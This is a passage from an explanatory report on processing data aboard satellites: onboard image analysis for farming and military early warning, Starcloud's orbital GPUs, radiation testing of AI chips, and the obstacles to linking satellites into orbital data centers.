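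The clearest commercial example is Pelican-4, an imaging satellite from the American company Planet. On March 25, 2026, it photographed an airport at Alice Springs, Australia, and an onboard Nvidia Jetson Orin searched the image for airplanes. Planet (2026) reports 80% accuracy on the raw image and says it is still improving the model. An airplane on a runway is easier to detect than a sick crop because it has a sharp outline and can be recognized without an image from the previous year.

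| Satellite | Processor | Task run in orbit | Accuracy | Data saved | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φsat-2 | Intel Myriad 2 | Unusual patches of sea | F1 of 94–97% after retraining, on the ground only | Not reported | About 5 minutes per image (estimate from before launch) |
| CogniSAT-6 | Intel Myriad X | Clouds, surface water, heat | 97%, 87% and over 99%, in ground tests | Not reported | About half a second per model run (ground test) |
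| Pelican-4 | Nvidia Jetson Orin | Airplanes | 80%, on an image taken in orbit | Not reported | Detection "in moments"; delivery within minutes is a goal |

It is not very surprising that figures for data saved are missing, since these were tests of whether the software works. Φsat-2 also has little need to reduce the data it sends. A typical image has about 16.8 million pixels in eight bands, or about 200 megabytes uncompressed at 12 bits per value. Albani and colleagues give about 12 acquisitions a day, or 2.4 gigabytes. Even a 50-megabit-per-second radio like the one on Prometheus Flint could send that in about six and a half minutes.

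### Attempts at information for farmers

Processing images on board makes more sense for Intuition-1, a satellite that the Polish company KP Labs launched in November 2023. Its camera records 192 narrow bands of color, compared with four on many ordinary imaging satellites, so each picture contains far more data. The extra bands may also reveal things that NDVI can't. ESA's *KP Labs Sp. z o.o. (PL)* describes a plan to estimate the soil's potassium, phosphate, magnesium and acidity on the satellite. According to ESA's *Seeing Beyond the Visible*, farmers currently have to collect soil samples and send them to a laboratory, which is slow and covers only a few points in each field.

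*Intuition-1 Spacecraft*, from nanosats.eu, forecasts a reduction in data from about 100 gigabytes a day to 300 megabytes, which would cut transmission time at 50 megabits per second from almost four and a half hours to 48 seconds. After the first year, KP Labs' *Intuition-1* (2024) reported that the computer had masked clouds and divided images by surface type in orbit. One image of Utah Lake showed the density of vegetation. KP Labs gave no accuracy figures for these results and reported no soil measurements.

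A project in Kenya in 2025 came closer to crop diagnosis. *AI-Enabled Onboard Edge Computing for Satellite Intelligence in Disaster Management*, from UN-SPIDER (the United Nations program for space-based disaster information), describes how 58 students from 13 universities wrote image-analysis algorithms and ran them in orbit with the company STAR.VISION. The results included crop health monitoring. UN-SPIDER does not report how accurate it was, so the project shows that such software can run on a satellite but not that a farmer could rely on its results.

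UN-SPIDER also says STAR.VISION's system cuts the data a satellite sends by up to 80%. That may be enough for some satellites, but the imaginary 1-meter satellite from the previous section would still have about 850 gigabytes a day to send through a link that can carry 600.

A more ambitious approach is to fly one general model that can learn many tasks. One such model is NASA and IBM's Prithvi, which was trained on years of satellite images. Operators could teach it to recognize a new problem, such as a crop disease, by sending up a small add-on instead of a new model. Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025), in *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, compressed Prithvi from 1.2 gigabytes to 73 megabytes and ran it on a computer outside the International Space Station. Running the model overheated the computer at first, and the safety system shut it down until the team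 reduced the number of processor cores in use.

On the space station, Prithvi analyzed stored images that the team had uploaded, because the camera attached to the computer had a power fault. It detected clouds and floods in them exactly as well as it had on the ground. NASA announced in May 2026 that Prithvi had run on two orbiting platforms, the station and the Australian satellite Kanyini. But Du and colleagues wrote in their paper that a fault had cut off Kanyini's camera and that the team used a ground copy of the satellite's hardware. Unless engineers later restored the camera, Prithvi was tested in orbit only on the space station.

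The ground copy took about ten minutes to search one Kanyini image for clouds or floods and used an average of 6.4 watts, which would fit within the 10 watts that Edge1 draws. Du and colleagues leave vegetation stress and crop identification for future work.

### How much speed is worth to a farm

When a fire can cross a field in an hour or floodwater can cut off livestock overnight, a warning within minutes is worth much more than one the next day. *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* (Thind, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gain from processing images on the satellite depends on which ground service it is compared with. The paper examines the mapping of burnt land for Italy's IRIDE satellite program, which aims to deliver first results in minutes to hours by processing images on board. Europe's regular fire-mapping service takes days, but its emergency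 service, which also works entirely on the ground, delivers in hours.

The regular service is delayed partly because it produces maps in periodic batches. Running the batches more often would shorten the wait without any new hardware in orbit. IRIDE's times are still targets, and Thind and colleagues were still working on adding a burnt-area model to the service. They expect it to complement the existing services rather than replace them.

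For slower problems, most of the delay comes before the satellite takes a clear picture. Suppose a satellite passes over a field every five days and clouds spoil half of the passes. If a problem starts at a random time, the average wait for a clear image is seven and a half days. If receiving and analyzing the image on the ground takes six hours, and an onboard computer could deliver the answer in ten minutes, the onboard computer would cut the total wait by about 3%. With daily passes and the same clouds, the average wait for a clear image would be a day and a half, and the onboard computer would cut the total by about 14%. Switching from five-day to daily passes would save the farmer six days on average, far more than the nearly six hours saved by the onboard computer.

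Getting an answer in ten minutes also requires a ground station or relay satellite within range. CogniSAT-6 can send a short message through other satellites, and Planet is also counting on links between satellites.

Many farm decisions would gain little even from instant delivery. Soil potassium changes slowly, and a farmer planning next season's fertilizer can wait a week for the map. Irrigation is more urgent, but it usually follows a schedule, and a day's delay rarely ruins a crop. A fast-moving pest outbreak justifies a quick alert, but the farmer still has to walk the field to identify the insect, and the damage may have been spreading for days before it lowered the NDVI.

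The advice also depends on information that the satellite doesn't have. For example, a dry field needs no water today if heavy rain is due tonight. To produce the advice on board, the operator would have to keep sending up weather forecasts, planting dates and irrigation records for millions of fields. Sending down one number per field and combining it with that data on the ground is much easier. So the onboard computer can take over the first step of the analysis, but a ground data center probably still writes the alert.

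### Whether to keep the raw images

ESA originally intended Φsat-2 to send down only the results of its onboard analysis. During the months of testing after launch, the team decided to give users the corrected images as well, because developers needed them to build and train their applications, according to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025). By March 2026 about 3,000 images were available for free. Φsat-2 is an experiment, and many of its users are developers who want images. A farmer may want only the results, but those depend on a model that somebody had to train. In the case of the false alarms over normal sea, engineers with only the results would have noticed a suspicious amount of sediment but would have had no images with which to correct the model.

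Even a cloud filter can throw away good images. Du and colleagues trained Prithvi to recognize clouds in images with 20-meter pixels, then tested it on images from Kanyini, whose pixels are 75 meters wide. It classified only 40% of the tiles correctly, and many of its mistakes were clear tiles labeled cloudy. A satellite that deleted those tiles would have lost much of its useful data. Accuracy rose to 97% after the team retrained the last part of the model on labeled Kanyini images. The team had those images only because the satellite sent some down before the fault.

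Old images also become more useful when methods improve. After years of working with NDVI, scientists developed the enhanced vegetation index (EVI), which corrects for haze and the soil beneath the plants, and better shows differences within dense vegetation. EVI uses blue light as well as red and near-infrared, so nobody can calculate it later if a satellite has sent down only NDVI values. The long-term averages needed to interpret a single NDVI reading also come from archives of old images.

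The argument for keeping everything is weaker when the downlink is full, because images that never reach the ground can't be archived or used to train models there. Intuition-1's designers had this situation in mind, which may become common as cameras record more bands.

For satellites with enough capacity, the test plan for CogniSAT-6 is a better model. The satellite sends a short summary through the inter-satellite link as soon as it has analyzed a scene, and the complete images follow later over the ordinary downlink. The farmer gets the warning early, and the archive stays complete. But the satellite sends slightly more data than before, so the operator can't count on a smaller downlink bill.

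## Detecting threats and giving early warning from orbit

Ward expects defense agencies to be early customers for computing in orbit. Saxena also reports Ward's interest in early warning, where a satellite issues an alert without first sending its pictures to the ground. Learning about a problem six hours sooner rarely helps a farmer much, but someone in the path of a short-range missile may have only five minutes.

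Ward's example was Starshield, SpaceX's line of satellites for government agencies. "If you're doing something like Starshield, you need early warning protection first," Ward said. This could mean warning people on the ground about missiles or ships, or warning the satellites about other spacecraft that come too close. Companies are working on both. SpaceX introduced Starshield in December 2022 for Earth observation, communications and hosted payloads. Much of the program is secret, and Ward's remark isn't evidence that its satellites already analyze images on board.

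### From observation to alert

Suppose a warship leaves harbor and the imaginary 1-meter satellite from the section on Edge1 photographs it. The delay before anyone can respond has four parts: the wait for a ground station or relay satellite, the transmission, the analysis, and the time people need to check the result and pass it on.

A picture of an area 10 kilometers square contains 100 million pixels and takes up about 800 megabytes. An alert giving a ship's type, position and time needs perhaps 1 kilobyte. A satellite with ten evenly spaced passes of eight minutes a day is out of contact for 136 minutes at a time, and the average wait for contact is about 64 minutes.

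The table compares four ways to deliver a warning. The satellite's own radio sends 1 gigabit per second, and the laser relay, like Kepler's, carries 2.5 gigabits per second. The slow relay carries 2,400 bits per second, about the speed of an Iridium satellite phone. The table assumes that a relay is always within reach, that the analysis takes one minute, and that people need five minutes to check and forward the result.

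| Step | Raw image to a ground station | Alert to a ground station | Raw image by laser relay | Alert by slow relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for contact | 64 minutes | 64 minutes | None | None |
| Transmission | 6 seconds | Under 1 second | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Analysis | 1 minute | During the wait | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Checking and forwarding | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
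| Total | 70 minutes | 69 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

For a single picture, an onboard computer is most useful when the satellite has only a slow relay, over which the raw picture would take a month to send. It saves almost no time if the satellite has no relay, or if it has a fast laser relay that can get the picture to a ground computer within seconds. With a laser relay, processing the picture onboard could even delay the alert. Engineers expected Φsat-2 to need about five minutes per image, and at that speed the onboard alert would arrive four minutes after the one from the ground.

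The case for processing images in orbit is stronger when the downlink is crowded, because a computer on the satellite can send a picture of a warship before thousands of pictures of empty sea.

Most published delivery times are goals. Planet, for example, aims to deliver results within minutes, and UN-SPIDER gives the same figure for disaster alerts. Neither separates the time the computer saves from the time the link saves.

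### Missile warning

Missile-warning satellites look for the heat of a rocket's exhaust, which is very bright in infrared light. Software can find it by subtracting each frame from the one before, which removes most of the unchanging background. The software then checks whether the remaining bright spots last and move as a missile would, and discards those that look like fires, gas flares or sunlight on clouds.

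A camera that watches for threats records video, so onboard processing is more attractive than it is for a single photograph. At 16.8 million pixels, 14 bits per pixel and ten frames a second, an infrared camera would produce about 2.3 gigabits per second and nearly fill one of Kepler's laser links. Sending only a list of 1,000 bright spots per frame, at 16 bytes each, would take 1.3 megabits per second.

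The US military has used onboard processing of this kind for years. The geosynchronous satellites of its Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the first of which launched in 2011, detect events on board and send them to the ground along with the unprocessed data, so analysts can compare every detection with the original measurements. At an altitude of about 36,000 kilometers, each satellite stays over roughly the same part of the Earth and in contact with a ground station, so there is no 64-minute wait.

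The military is still investing in the ground half of the system. SpaceWar's *Military Space News* lists the Space Force's acceptance of FORGE, a missile-warning ground system from SciTec. It also lists a design milestone, well before any result in orbit, for missile-tracking satellites that Sierra Space is building for the Space Development Agency. The agency is assembling a network in low Earth orbit, where a satellite is closer to the missile and can follow it after the engines burn out and it becomes much dimmer. But the missile soon passes out of view, and the satellite has to hand over tracking to a neighbor. Short lists of positions are much easier to send than video, so there is more reason to process data onboard in this network than in geosynchronous orbit.

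### Tests of threat detection

The Missile Defense Agency has also sponsored a test closer to Ward's idea of a small computer beside a camera, although its targets were ships. NOVI (2025), an American maker of satellite computers, announced that its SEED experiment on the International Space Station had detected vessels in real time. SEED is mainly a test of the computer and software. Its camera records visible light, so it can't do the work of an infrared missile-warning sensor.

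NOVI reported a second test in March 2026 with Syntiant, a company that develops low-power AI. On a commercial satellite, they ran quantized neural networks, which store their numbers with fewer bits to save memory and energy. *Syntiant and Novi Space Successfully Demonstrate Low-Power AI Inference in Orbit* (donmcgee, 2026) describes using the networks to detect vehicles and ships.

The Polish startup ARES Shield AI plans to build a module that attaches to a customer's satellite and protects it from other spacecraft. Sensors and AI software would detect and classify approaching spacecraft, and a microwave emitter could then disable their electronics. SatNews reported on November 24, 2026 that the company had tested object detection aboard a spacecraft from the Italian company D-Orbit. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Wrocławska firma podpisała kontrakt w USA. Broń mikrofalowa ochroni satelity*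 (2026), the startup is from Wrocław and Grzegorz Zwoliński, a co-founder of the satellite maker SatRev, is behind it. Wall (2026) reported in *Polish startup Ares Shield hired to protect data center satellites* that Lonestar Data Holdings, which stores customers' data in space, had signed a contract worth up to $6 million for this protection.

The module Lonestar is paying for has to detect objects and also distinguish an "inspector" satellite that wants to steal data from a harmless one on a nearby orbit, though the two may look the same. Collision warning involves a related problem. SpaceWatch.GLOBAL's *AI Can Flag Orbital Risk. The Harder Task Is Trustworthy Collision Assessment* (2026) argues that a reliable assessment needs good orbital data, validated models and coordination between operators. The owner of a hostile satellite won't coordinate, which makes the problem harder for ARES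 Shield AI.

The American defense company Anduril put its first satellite into orbit in July 2026 to demonstrate space domain awareness, the tracking of other objects in orbit (Biesecker, *First Anduril Satellite On Orbit is for Space Domain Awareness*, 2026). The satellite is about the size of an oven and flies at about 590 kilometers, according to TechSpot's *Anduril's first satellite has night vision for catching rivals* (2026). It is useful whether computers process its images on board or on the ground, so its launch alone is weak evidence of demand for orbital computing.

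| Project | Sensor and computer | Task | Result or stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIRS | Infrared sensors; onboard signal processor | Missile launches | In service; sends detections and raw data |
| SEED | Visible-light camera; NOVI's radiation-tolerant computer | Ships | Detected vessels in a test on the space station |
| Syntiant and NOVI | Satellite imagery; NOVI's SP240 computer | Vehicles and ships | Detected objects in a test on a commercial satellite |
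| ARES Shield AI | Planned module with sensors and AI software | Approaching spacecraft | Object-detection test on a D-Orbit spacecraft |
| Anduril-216 | Night-vision sensor | Other objects in orbit | Demonstration satellite, launched in July 2026 |

Detection rates for military systems are rarely public, partly because an adversary could learn from them what the systems miss, so it is hard for outsiders to compare these projects. A company may say its software detected ships without saying how many it missed or how often it mistook a wave for a ship. Pelican-4's 80% accuracy on airplanes is more informative, though it comes from one image of one airport.

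China is building on a larger scale. According to *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) by NSDPI, an institute at the University of Virginia, China launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025 and plans more than 2,000. The satellites would process imagery in orbit and send down only the critical information. NSDPI considers the purpose mainly strategic, since China uses only 20 to 30% of its ground-based data center capacity and doesn't need more in space.

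Even this constellation would be small next to a ground data center. Each satellite would be rated at a little over 700 trillion operations a second, so 2,000 of them would have about the same combined rated speed as 700 Nvidia H100s, GPUs introduced in 2022. On the ground, those GPUs would draw roughly 1 megawatt, a twenty-fifth of the power limit for data centers in several Ohio towns.

### What a few minutes are worth

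A warship at 20 knots covers about 37 kilometers in an hour. If an alert arrives 70 minutes after the photograph, the ship could be anywhere within 43 kilometers of its last known position, an area of about 5,900 square kilometers. If the alert arrives after six minutes, the area is 43 square kilometers. A patrol aircraft could search the smaller area in minutes but might need hours to search the larger one.

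Saving time can matter even more when the threat is a missile. If the flight lasts five minutes and the alert takes three, people on the ground have two minutes to reach a shelter. An alert after one minute would give them four.

Commercial buyers have less reason to pay for this. Most large cargo ships broadcast their position by radio, so an insurer can follow them without a photograph, whereas a warship or a smuggler can switch the transmitter off. D-Orbit's *Advanced Services* offers to detect unauthorized vessels and quickly alert coastal or border authorities, which are also government customers.

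If onboard alerts cost an extra $1 million a year and produce 20 urgent warnings, each warning costs $50,000, far more than most farmers would gain from learning about a dry field a few hours sooner. A modern American destroyer costs about $2 billion, so a navy could justify that price if one warning in 40,000 saved a ship. A wildfire agency might also pay, but it has to compare the price with that of more lookout cameras and fire engines.

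Military buyers also have to plan for attacks on their ground stations. NSDPI argues that processing data near the sensor would help a mission continue if an enemy attacked the stations or the networks between them. A short alert also helps, because the satellite can repeat it many times or send it slowly in a form that is harder to jam. But the satellite still needs at least one working path to the ground, and the people who receive the alert need a way to pass it on.

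### False alarms and missed threats

Real threats are rare, so even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms. The 1-meter satellite's daily images contain about 2 million tiles. If 20 of them show a warship, a model that detects 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would give the operator 19 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones.

The operator could require two detections in separate images. If the errors were independent, this would cut the false alarms to about two a day while still finding 18 of the 20 ships. But a rock that looks like a ship in one image will probably look like one in the next, so many false alarms would remain. A stored map of rocks and oil platforms would remove some of them.

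Checking an alert is difficult when the raw image is still in orbit. The satellite could send the alert first, then a small picture of the suspected ship. At about 30 kilobytes, the picture would take 100 seconds to send over the slow relay, which is fast enough for most decisions about ships.

Missed threats are harder to notice because they produce no alert. Checking random samples of rejected tiles would reveal them only slowly. If only 20 tiles in 2 million contain a warship, a daily sample of 10,000 tiles would turn up a missed warship about once every 200 days. Testing the model on the navy's own ships, whose positions are already known, would measure the miss rate much faster.

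### Updates and security

A military model needs frequent updates because the other side can change what the model has to recognize, for example with decoys or new camouflage. Syntiant and NOVI retrained their models and had them running on the satellite again in under 24 hours, according to donmcgee. That speed is arguably more important than the detections themselves. An update can also introduce new mistakes, so the operator needs time to test it first. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, ran extensive tests in simulations and in the laboratory before it sent up a neural network to control a satellite.

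Attackers can also get in through the channel used for software updates. Satellites should accept new software only if it carries a digital signature, which requires a secret key to create. CYSAT, which runs conferences on space cybersecurity, reported that the software check on a CubeSpace reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite, didn't use a signature. It also reported a flaw in a satellite radio that put 28 missions at risk.

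An attacker who could replace the model might install one trained to ignore one class of ship. An operator who received only alerts couldn't tell this apart from a day when no ships of that class were present. Regular samples of raw images would also help here, provided that the attacker couldn't choose which images were sampled.

CYSAT reports that the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates American spy satellites, has combined its cyber operations and security in an office with more than 600 staff. The office's $250 million budget (Waterman, 2026, *NRO Official Details New Cyber Office With $250M Budget*) covers much more than onboard AI, but it gives an idea of what a serious buyer spends on security, and few startups could afford anything similar.

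### Who confirms an alert

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's warning satellites reported the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radar showed none. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. A better model might have recognized the reflection, but Petrov's decision relied on information the satellites didn't have.

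American missile warning crews also seek confirmation from a second kind of sensor, normally ground radar. The radar can detect a missile only after it rises above the horizon, which may be several minutes after launch. If a commander has to wait for the radar anyway, a satellite alert that arrives two minutes sooner doesn't allow an earlier decision to strike back, but it gives people more time to take shelter, move aircraft or point another sensor at the missile. Faster alerts help most with these steps because they do little harm if the alarm is false.

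Engineers have begun to test similar checks for the commands that satellites carry out. In August 2026, the American company Shield AI (unrelated to ARES Shield AI) announced that its Hivemind software had run on a NOVI satellite. Shield AI (2026) describes an experiment in which the real satellite led five virtual ones, and Hivemind balanced requests for images against battery charge and where each satellite was pointing. A framework from Sedaro checked the plans and approved 189 commands, according to Defence Connect's *Shield AI demonstrates Hivemind autonomy in orbit aboard NOVI satellite*. The framework predicts the effects of a decision so that operators can validate the decision first. The check can stop a command that would drain the battery, but it can't establish whether a ship in an image is hostile.

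Confirmation matters most for ARES Shield AI's planned microwave weapon, since a mistake could destroy another country's satellite. An inspector satellite usually needs hours or days to match its target's orbit before it can stay close. That leaves plenty of time to send images to the ground and ask a person, so the weapon has little need for a computer that decides alone.

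## Data-center chips in orbit: Starcloud and other trials

Most of the satellites described so far use processors that draw tens of watts at most to work on images taken from space. The American startup Starcloud wants to sell computing to customers on Earth. In November 2025 it launched an Nvidia H100, the first data-center GPU in orbit.

### One GPU on a 60-kilogram satellite

The satellite, Starcloud-1, was meant to test whether an H100 could work reliably despite the radiation. A month after the launch, GeekWire reported that Starcloud had used the chip to train NanoGPT, a small language model, on the complete works of Shakespeare. Nobody had trained a language model in space before. The trained model produced sentences such as "They can it like you from me speak." Starcloud-1 also ran Gemma, a model Google had already trained, which answered questions fluently.

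Both tasks were small. Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma* describes a compact version of Gemma that runs on an Nvidia Jetson chip at about 11 watts, so a chatbot in orbit doesn't need an H100. Training the largest models takes months on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to van Berkel's *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Starcloud-1 provided evidence that an ordinary data-center GPU can survive a launch and do useful work in orbit. Another GPU on board, an Nvidia A6000, failed during the launch, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres*.

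By March 2026 Starcloud-1 was also doing its first commercial job, processing radar data from Capella Space's satellites. Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, had told GeekWire that this would save Capella from waiting days for slow radio links to the ground. It would do so only if the data traveled directly from Capella's satellites to Starcloud-1, because data sent up from the ground would already have come down over those links.

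It is unclear how long the H100 has run. *Orbital elements of STARCLOUD-1* lists the satellite as still in orbit on February 28, 2026, at 15.2 orbits a day, which corresponds to an altitude of about 500 kilometers. These data don't show whether the GPU was switched on. Johnston has spoken of "an enormous amount of telemetry" without giving running times or error rates.

Limited power may have kept the runs short. GeekWire reported that the next satellite, Starcloud-2, would generate about 100 times as much power as the first. Starcloud now gives Starcloud-2's power as 8 kilowatts, which implies around 80 watts for Starcloud-1. An H100 needs at least 350 watts at full load, so Starcloud-1 could have run its chip at full load for less than a quarter of the time, using stored battery power. This estimate is rough because the plans for Starcloud-2 may have changed between the two statements.

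In August The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside Starcloud had verified its claimed firsts. Nvidia invested a reported $25 million after studying the flight data, but it also has a commercial interest because it sells chips.

Even a full set of flight data would not show what orbital computing costs at scale. Starcloud-1 needed a whole satellite and its engineering team for one working H100, while a large fleet would spread such costs over thousands of chips. But the fleet would also have to pay for large radiators, fast links and regular replacements, which a single test satellite avoids.

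### From 16 kilowatts to 88,000 satellites

Starcloud-2 is late. Starcloud once promised on its website that the satellite would be fully operational by 2026, and GeekWire later gave October 2026 as the launch date. The company has now booked two of these satellites on shared flights in 2027, and they will run inference for customers including US government agencies. Boyle (2026) reports in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* that a separate Starcloud payload will go to lunar orbit in 2028 on a Firefly Aerospace spacecraft.

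The two Starcloud-2 satellites will have 16 kilowatts between them. Starcloud's eventual goal is 20 gigawatts, more than a million times as much, from up to 88,000 satellites of about 200 kilowatts and three tons each. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has accepted the application for filing, according to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation*, which means only that the paperwork passed an initial review. Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026) dates this step to March 13 but misleadingly says the FCC "accepted the scheme." On November 25 the FCC approved part of SpaceX's Starmind constellation and called it the first US authorization of its kind, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), so Starcloud was presumably still waiting for approval.

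Johnston wants to build 100 satellites a week. S&P Global's *New space economy drives orbital data center push* (2026) gives five years as a typical lifespan in low Earth orbit. With that lifespan, 100 a week could sustain at most 26,000 satellites, or about 5 gigawatts. Keeping 88,000 in service would take almost 340 a week. Johnston told SpaceNews that the plan depends on frequent flights of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, and that Starship would probably not carry commercial payloads like Starcloud's until 2029 or 2030 (*Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*).

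Starcloud would have to remove old satellites as fast as it launched new ones. In its *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*, part of its FCC application, the company promises that at least 99% of satellites will steer themselves into the atmosphere at the end of their lives and sets a target of 99.9%. For 88,000 satellites, those rates would mean 88 to 880 failures per generation. A dead satellite in the highest planned orbit, at 850 kilometers, could take 16 years to fall.

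For now, Starcloud's customers want something close to onboard processing. Johnston told SpaceNews that early demand comes from specialized work, particularly analyzing Earth observation data, for which Starcloud can charge 100 or even 1,000 times the usual price per GPU-hour. That is a sensible way to start a business, but it doesn't draw customers away from data centers on the ground.

Starcloud has one agreement at the scale of a data center. The cloud provider Crusoe would install its own chips in Starcloud's satellites and pay 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for 10 gigawatts over five years from 2032, a total of $13.1 billion. The agreement is evidence that Crusoe wants cheap power in the 2030s, but not that Starcloud can supply it at that price.

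### Radiation tests of AI chips

Starcloud has put chips through three rounds of proton testing and one of heavy-ion testing, but Johnston gave SpaceNews no results. Google has published detailed figures for its own AI processor, the TPU, from Project Suncatcher, a research effort to build a data center from many solar-powered satellites. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes the project.

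The team placed a Trillium TPU and its host server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, and ran AI software as the radiation dose accumulated. A satellite in Suncatcher's planned orbit, with shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 rads over five years. The chip's fast stacked memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads. Everything else still worked at 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested.

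So the slow damage looks manageable in that orbit, where the memory can tolerate nearly three times the expected dose. At the much higher dose SatNews estimated for an altitude of 2,000 kilometers, the same memory would reach its limit within two or three months.

Sudden errors are a bigger concern. The table gives the expected rate of each kind of error at 150 rads a year, calculated from the doses at which Google saw them.

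| Error | Average dose per error | Expected rate in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 17 rads | 9 a year per chip |
| Memory error that the check bits reveal but cannot repair | 44 rads | 3 or 4 a year per chip |
| Crash traced to the host's memory | 400 rads | 1 every 2.7 years per host |
| Crash traced to the host's central processor | 450 rads | 1 every 3 years per host |
| Crash of the TPU | 5,000 rads | 1 every 33 years per chip |

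Nine silent errors a year hardly matter for inference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that if a chip gives one answer per second, about one answer in 3 million will fail. Errors can matter more in training because all the chips repeatedly combine their results, so one wrong number can spread to the whole model. A machine with 100,000 such chips would have a silent error every 36 seconds on average. Ground data centers have silent errors too, and engineers know how to catch some of them, but the team says the effect on training needs further study. The beam contained only protons, while satellites also encounter heavier particles.

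A test of a much smaller AI processor shows how hard it can be to notice a silent error. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran an image classifier on a programmable chip under a proton beam. They delivered 43 billion protons per square centimeter, roughly 5 kilorads by Google's conversion. During one fault, the processor misclassified 39 images in a row, each time naming a category that none of the test images belonged to. It kept working at normal speed, so a watchdog timer would not have detected the fault.

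That experiment used both a narrow beam centered on the processor and a wide beam that also hit the memory and other parts of the board. All nine faults began under the wide beam, which suggests that testing an AI chip by itself can miss the weakest part of the computer.

Storage is one such part. *Learning in Orbit* (2026), which describes training a model on board a spacecraft, includes proton tests that The Aerospace Corporation ran on four solid-state drives. At an altitude of about 500 kilometers, the drive it recommends would have an estimated one fault requiring a restart every two years and a 10% chance of failing permanently within two years. At the same rate, about 22% would fail within five years. That is much lower than the failure rate SatNews reported for drives on the International Space Station, but a satellite operator would still need spares.

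### Linking satellites into one computer

A model that fits on one satellite can answer questions without using other satellites, so only the questions and answers, which are usually small, have to be transmitted. Johnston plans to run this kind of inference for tasks that can tolerate delays of more than 50 milliseconds, such as writing code or customer service. Starcloud's debris report says its satellites will not fly close together, and Johnston doesn't expect to train models in space soon because that would require docking parts together into a large structure.

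Johnston also predicts that training will make up less than 1% of AI work in five years, a forecast that serves Starcloud's interests. Van Berkel reports that the power needed to train the largest models has been growing 2.2-fold a year, so inference would have to grow extremely fast for Johnston to be right.

Training on many satellites requires very fast links. In one common method, each group of processors holds a copy of the model and learns from different data, and the groups exchange their corrections after every step. The table shows how long one exchange takes for a model with a trillion parameters, if each correction is one byte and a satellite sends the whole set once. Real systems can reduce the resulting delay by calculating while they transmit.

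| Link | Speed | One exchange | 100,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's relay network | 2.5 gigabits per second | 53 minutes | 10 years |
| Starcloud's planned laser terminals | 25 gigabits per second | 5 minutes | 1 year |
| Starlink's lasers | 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 3 months |
| Google's laboratory test, in one direction | 800 gigabits per second | 10 seconds | 12 days |
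| Google's target | 10 terabits per second | 0.8 seconds | 22 hours |

Google wants to make laser links between satellites about 100 times as fast as the best commercial ones, using the kind of equipment that sends many colors of light down one fiber in ground data centers. That equipment needs hundreds of times more light at the receiver than a long-range space link delivers. Over 5,000 kilometers, a laser beam spreads to almost 200 meters across, so most of the light misses the other satellite's 10-centimeter telescope. Halving the distance quadruples the light received. Satellites within about a kilometer of each other can also use several separate beams side by side.

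The satellites therefore have to fly in formation. Google's example has 81 of them within a kilometer of a central satellite, at an altitude of 650 kilometers, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. A satellite in a slightly higher orbit takes longer to go around the Earth and falls behind, so Google's design gives every satellite an orbit with the same period but a slightly different shape. The cluster then stretches and contracts twice per orbit and returns to nearly the same arrangement. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly distorts the pattern, but the simulations suggest that correcting this would take little fuel.

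Nobody has flown such a formation, and a larger one would be harder to control. Van Berkel considers a 1-gigawatt machine made of 8,000 satellites. Each satellite would have about 100 kilowatts, close to the 120 kilowatts of a modern rack of GPUs. At Google's spacing, a flat formation of 8,000 satellites would be about 20 kilometers across. It would need at least 32,000 laser beams, each aimed at a moving target. Debris from one broken satellite could also hit its neighbors.

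The pattern of the connections matters as well as their speed. Van Berkel compares patterns by counting the links that cross between two halves of the machine. On the ground, layers of switches let every rack in one half communicate with a rack in the other at full speed, which gives 4,000 simultaneous paths for 8,000 racks even with one cable per rack. If each satellite connects only to its four nearest neighbors, the number of paths is about the square root of 8,000, or 89. A cube-shaped formation with six links per satellite would have 400. Programmers can reduce the problem by keeping most traffic between neighbors, but van Berkel cites calculations for ground hardware in which communication took 20 to 50% of the training time for GPT-3, a 2020 model. The paper concludes that inference in orbit may be feasible but that training the largest models there is unlikely to compete with training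 on the ground.

A technician can replace a TPU that fails on the ground, but in orbit the simplest solution is to launch spare chips. If 5% of the chips failed each year, 77% would still work after five years, so an operator who needed 100 at the end would have to launch about 130. A system used for training would lose more performance than this suggests, because the remaining satellites would also have to route their traffic around any that failed.

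A company could avoid some of these problems by keeping the satellites independent. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes using both designs: scattered satellites that do smaller jobs near their users and carry traffic, and tight formations that act as data centers. The scattered design is much closer to what companies have already flown.

### China, the space station and rocket stages

Other projects deal with the linking and repair problems in different ways, mostly on paper so far.

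| Project | Hardware | Power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | One H100 on the first satellite; several GPUs on each of the next | 8 kilowatts per Starcloud-2 | One satellite launched; two booked for 2027 |
| Project Suncatcher | Google TPUs | Not yet fixed in the 2025 design | Ground tests published; demonstration with Planet planned for 2027 |
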